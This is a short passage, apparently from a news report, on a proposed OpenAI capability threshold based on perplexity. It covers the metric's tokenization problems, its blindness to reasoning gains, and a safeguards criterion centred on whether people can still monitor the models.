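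Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a text, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 2,000. If the first has a perplexity of 9, the second has a perplexity of 3, although they predict the text equally well. Measuring the loss per character would solve this problem, but the laboratories would also need to use the same text. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

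Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a threshold based on it alone could miss a change like the arrival of reasoning models. This is why the other evaluations matter. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the safeguards criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
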